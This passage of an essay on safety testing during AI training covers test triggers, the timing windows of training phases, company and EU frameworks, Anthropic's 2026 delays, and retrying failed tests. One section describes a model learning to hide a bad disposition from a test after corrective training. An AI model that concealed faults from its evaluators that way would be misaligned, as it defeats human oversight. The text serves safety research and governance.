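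They would then have to change something, because training on the same data in the same order would produce the same fault again. Changing only the order might not prevent the fault if it is canalized.

### What should trigger a test?

The first company frameworks mostly tied testing to compute. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. OpenAI's draft framework of the same year called for tests after every twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework set a goal of testing after every sixfold increase.

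These rules suit comparisons between one model and the next, but they leave long gaps between tests within a training run. If developers test at every fourfold increase and the last test falls at the end of training, the previous test came a quarter of the way through. With a factor of *k*, the final gap is 1 − 1/*k* of the run, so keeping it below a tenth would require a factor of about 1.1.

Calendar triggers are simpler, but the amount of progress in a month can change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Estimates ranged from 1.1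 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis. At those rates, three months between tests would cover progress that used to take 3.3 to 8.7 months. A trigger based on raw compute would also miss the acceleration.

A third option is to test when the model changes, for example when a known precursor of a skill appears, as in Howe's small transformers. The timing adapts to fast and slow runs, but the expected change may never happen. A test triggered by the fourth state, for instance, would never have happened in the two failed PolyPythia runs, which skipped that state. Developers could guard against this by testing after a change in the model, a set amount of compute or a set date, whichever comes first.

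### How wide is the window?

The timing of the phases in van der Wal and colleagues' 143,000-step runs shows how much a schedule can depend on the model. With 160 million weights, the move from the third state to the fourth came at about 61,000 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 1,500. With 410 million weights, it came at about 73,000 steps, with a standard deviation of 20,900. These are the windows within two standard deviations of the average, rounded to the nearest thousand steps and cut off at zero:

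| Transition | 160 million weights | 410 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| First to second state | 2,000 | 0–63,000 |
| Second to third | 16,000–20,000 | 0–83,000 |
| Third to fourth | 58,000–64,000 | 31,000–115,000 |
| Fourth to fifth | 97,000–103,000 | 104,000–124,000 |

In the smaller models, the windows don't overlap, so developers could put a gate between any two transitions. To catch the third transition, they could test every thousand steps from 58,000 to 64,000, which takes seven tests. In the larger models, the same plan takes 85 tests. The first three windows also overlap, so developers often can't tell from the step count alone which state a model is in.

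Even these windows are too narrow for the larger models. The figures leave out the two failed runs, and the remaining eight give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the transition times follow a bell curve, a window with a 95 per cent chance of including the next run's third transition would stretch from about step 21,000 to step 125,000, or nearly three quarters of training. Part of the spread may be an artefact, though, because the team used all ten runs, including the two failures, to define the states.

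Extrapolating from smaller models wouldn't have helped much either. From the smallest of the five model sizes to the largest, the third transition came at an average of 72,000, 69,000, 58,000, 61,000 and 73,000 steps, with no steady trend. A developer who used the window from the 160-million-weight models would have expected the transition too early in the average larger run.

The order was the same in all eight of the larger runs that didn't fail, so a gate tied to the state rather than the step count would have worked despite the variation. But the method isn't ready for use during training, because Van der Wal and colleagues standardized the measurements across seeds, and a developer with only one run has no other seeds to compare it with.

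These phases also describe statistics of the weights, not dangerous abilities. The team leaves open whether the transitions match the formation of particular circuits. The timing of a hazardous skill or a change in honesty could be more regular than that of these phases, or much less regular.

### What companies and regulators require

Anthropic's original policy came close to staged oversight. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without such safeguards.

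Anthropic substantially rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has been in force since July and centres on a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with rules for outside review. Anthropic describes the framework as voluntary. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, covers a review before internal deployment and monitoring during training. Monitoring can reveal a problem partway through a run, but it becomes a gate only if a rule determines what happens next. The report lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities may change suddenly with scale.

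Other frameworks put most of their firm requirements near the end of development. OpenAI's April 2025 framework required safeguards before release for models that reached the "high" capability level, and required them during development only at the "critical" level. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework called for a safety review before the release of models that reached certain capability levels, and before large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research.

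The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, comes closer to gates within a training run. Companies that sign it agree to do a full risk assessment before they put one of the most capable models on the market, and lighter tests at trigger points throughout the model's life. Each company chooses and justifies its own trigger points, which can be based on time, training compute or stage of development, among other things, so two signatories might test at different stages. The code is voluntary, though companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

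### The delays of November 2026

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it was delaying the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (passage reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). It wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of the model's alignment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies need to slow down enough to develop the technology safely. He says that no incident prompted the delay, and that six weeks is a lot in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

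The company also adopted a waiting period of 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, but said that Anthropic might lengthen the period over time (BNN Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company had also limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. All of these gates come before or after a model's training, not during it.

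Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a forecasting model to estimate how much these delays slow AI progress. In the model, the pretraining delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid AI progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone it by about two months. These figures measure only lost time, not whether Anthropic will use the six weeks to make its next model safer, which was the stated purpose.

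Amodei wants companies to assess risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and would let the government block either step. Johnson reports that Amodei would rather halt models that lack matching safeguards than limit the compute for AI research, because halting models rewards companies for building safer technology. Lifland prefers the compute limits, and expects disputes over any decision to block a model because risk assessment is still immature.

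A dispute that same month supports Lifland's concern. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a threshold in Anthropic's current policy, which is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. This threshold is in the middle of METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9. Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

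This threshold concerns the pace of a whole company's research, but a gate within a training run could have the same problem. If the pass mark lies within the result's margin of error, people can cite the same data for continuing or for stopping. The plan should therefore specify in advance which measurement counts and what happens when the result is uncertain. The cautious rule is to treat the threshold as crossed until better evidence shows otherwise.

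### Training until the model passes

Developers whose model fails at a gate will want to try again, but a pass on a later attempt may be much weaker evidence that the model is good. The simplest case is repeating an unreliable test on the same model. Suppose that half of all models have a bad disposition, and that a test detects it 80 per cent of the time and never fails a good model. A model that passes on the first attempt has a 17 per cent chance of being bad. If developers allow five independent attempts and accept any pass, the chance rises to 40 per cent.

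They could train a new model with a different seed, but the earlier failure is still evidence about the recipe. Suppose it is equally likely that every run of the recipe produces the bad disposition or that only one in ten does. With the same test, a model that passes on the first run has a 20 per cent chance of being bad. If the first model fails and the second passes, the second has a 69 per cent chance of being bad. An outsider who heard only about the second run would greatly underestimate the risk. The more canalized the fault is, the less a new seed helps, because each rerun is mostly another chance for a bad model to pass the test.

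Training directly against the failed test may be worse, since it may only teach the model to hide the fault, as Hubinger warned about deception. Suppose each round of corrective training has a 10 per cent chance of removing the fault and a 30 per cent chance of only hiding it from the test. If developers keep training each model until it passes, three quarters of the models will still be faulty.

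Developers need not abandon a model after one failure. They could record every attempt, limit the number of retries, and keep a second set of tests that nobody uses to guide the training. Outside evaluators could hold those tests. According to Johnson, Anthropic has already given METR and other evaluators access to its models similar to an employee's. Even a secret test becomes less useful over time, because developers learn a little about it each time they act on its result, so evaluators would have to keep writing new ones.

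### Costs and later additions

Frequent gates could slow training. In a 90-day run with ten gates and two days of testing at each, stopping every time would add 20 days. Developers could instead continue training while they test a copy, and discard the extra steps if the copy fails. If copies failed at one gate in ten, developers would discard an average of about two days of training per run.

Continuing to train past a gate is reasonable while the model only predicts stored text, since it can't act on anything outside the training program. It is riskier during reinforcement learning with real tools, where the model takes actions as it learns. In that case, developers should stop at the gate, even though stopping costs more.

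A model can still gain abilities after it has passed every gate. Better prompts, a web browser or a program that lets it work for hours may allow it to do things it couldn't do in the test. Developers can reduce this problem by testing with the best tools they have and leaving a margin for better ones. If new tools have tended to raise the score on a dangerous task by as much as 20 percentage points, and a safeguard becomes necessary at 60 per cent, the gate should require the safeguard at 40 per cent.

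The margin covers only improvements of a familiar size, and stricter rules about training wouldn't fix that. Under Amodei's proposal, a company would assess a model when it starts training it or using it internally, so giving a powerful new tool to a model already in use wouldn't trigger an assessment. Developers would therefore have to repeat the tests when they add a major tool, even if the weights haven't changed since the last gate.
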